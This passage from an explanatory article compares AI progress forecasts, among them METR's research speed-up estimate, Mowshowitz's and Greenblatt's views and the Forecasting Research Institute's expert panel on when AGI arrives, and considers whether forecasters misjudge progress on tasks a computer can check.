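Other graders disagree because they compare different things. Naam finds that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's twofold speed-up means reality is several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be correct, because AI might speed up research by doing many short tasks quickly without being able to finish a long one.

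Some forecasts have been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's central estimate is about two. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts and forecasters with outstanding records. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the forecasters' is 2047. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

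The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is evidence about the experts' shorter-term forecasts, but it applies only partly to their forecasts for 2050, because someone can underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and still be right that offices will change slowly. Naam draws roughly this distinction between METR's tasks and OpenAI's.

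These results suggest that forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI scores would rise on tasks that a computer can check, and to overestimate how fast AI would master work that a computer can't check. A reader can use this pattern to judge the month-long claim. The results don't yet show a general bias towards optimism or caution among AI forecasters, because the results are few and several depend on the same benchmarks.
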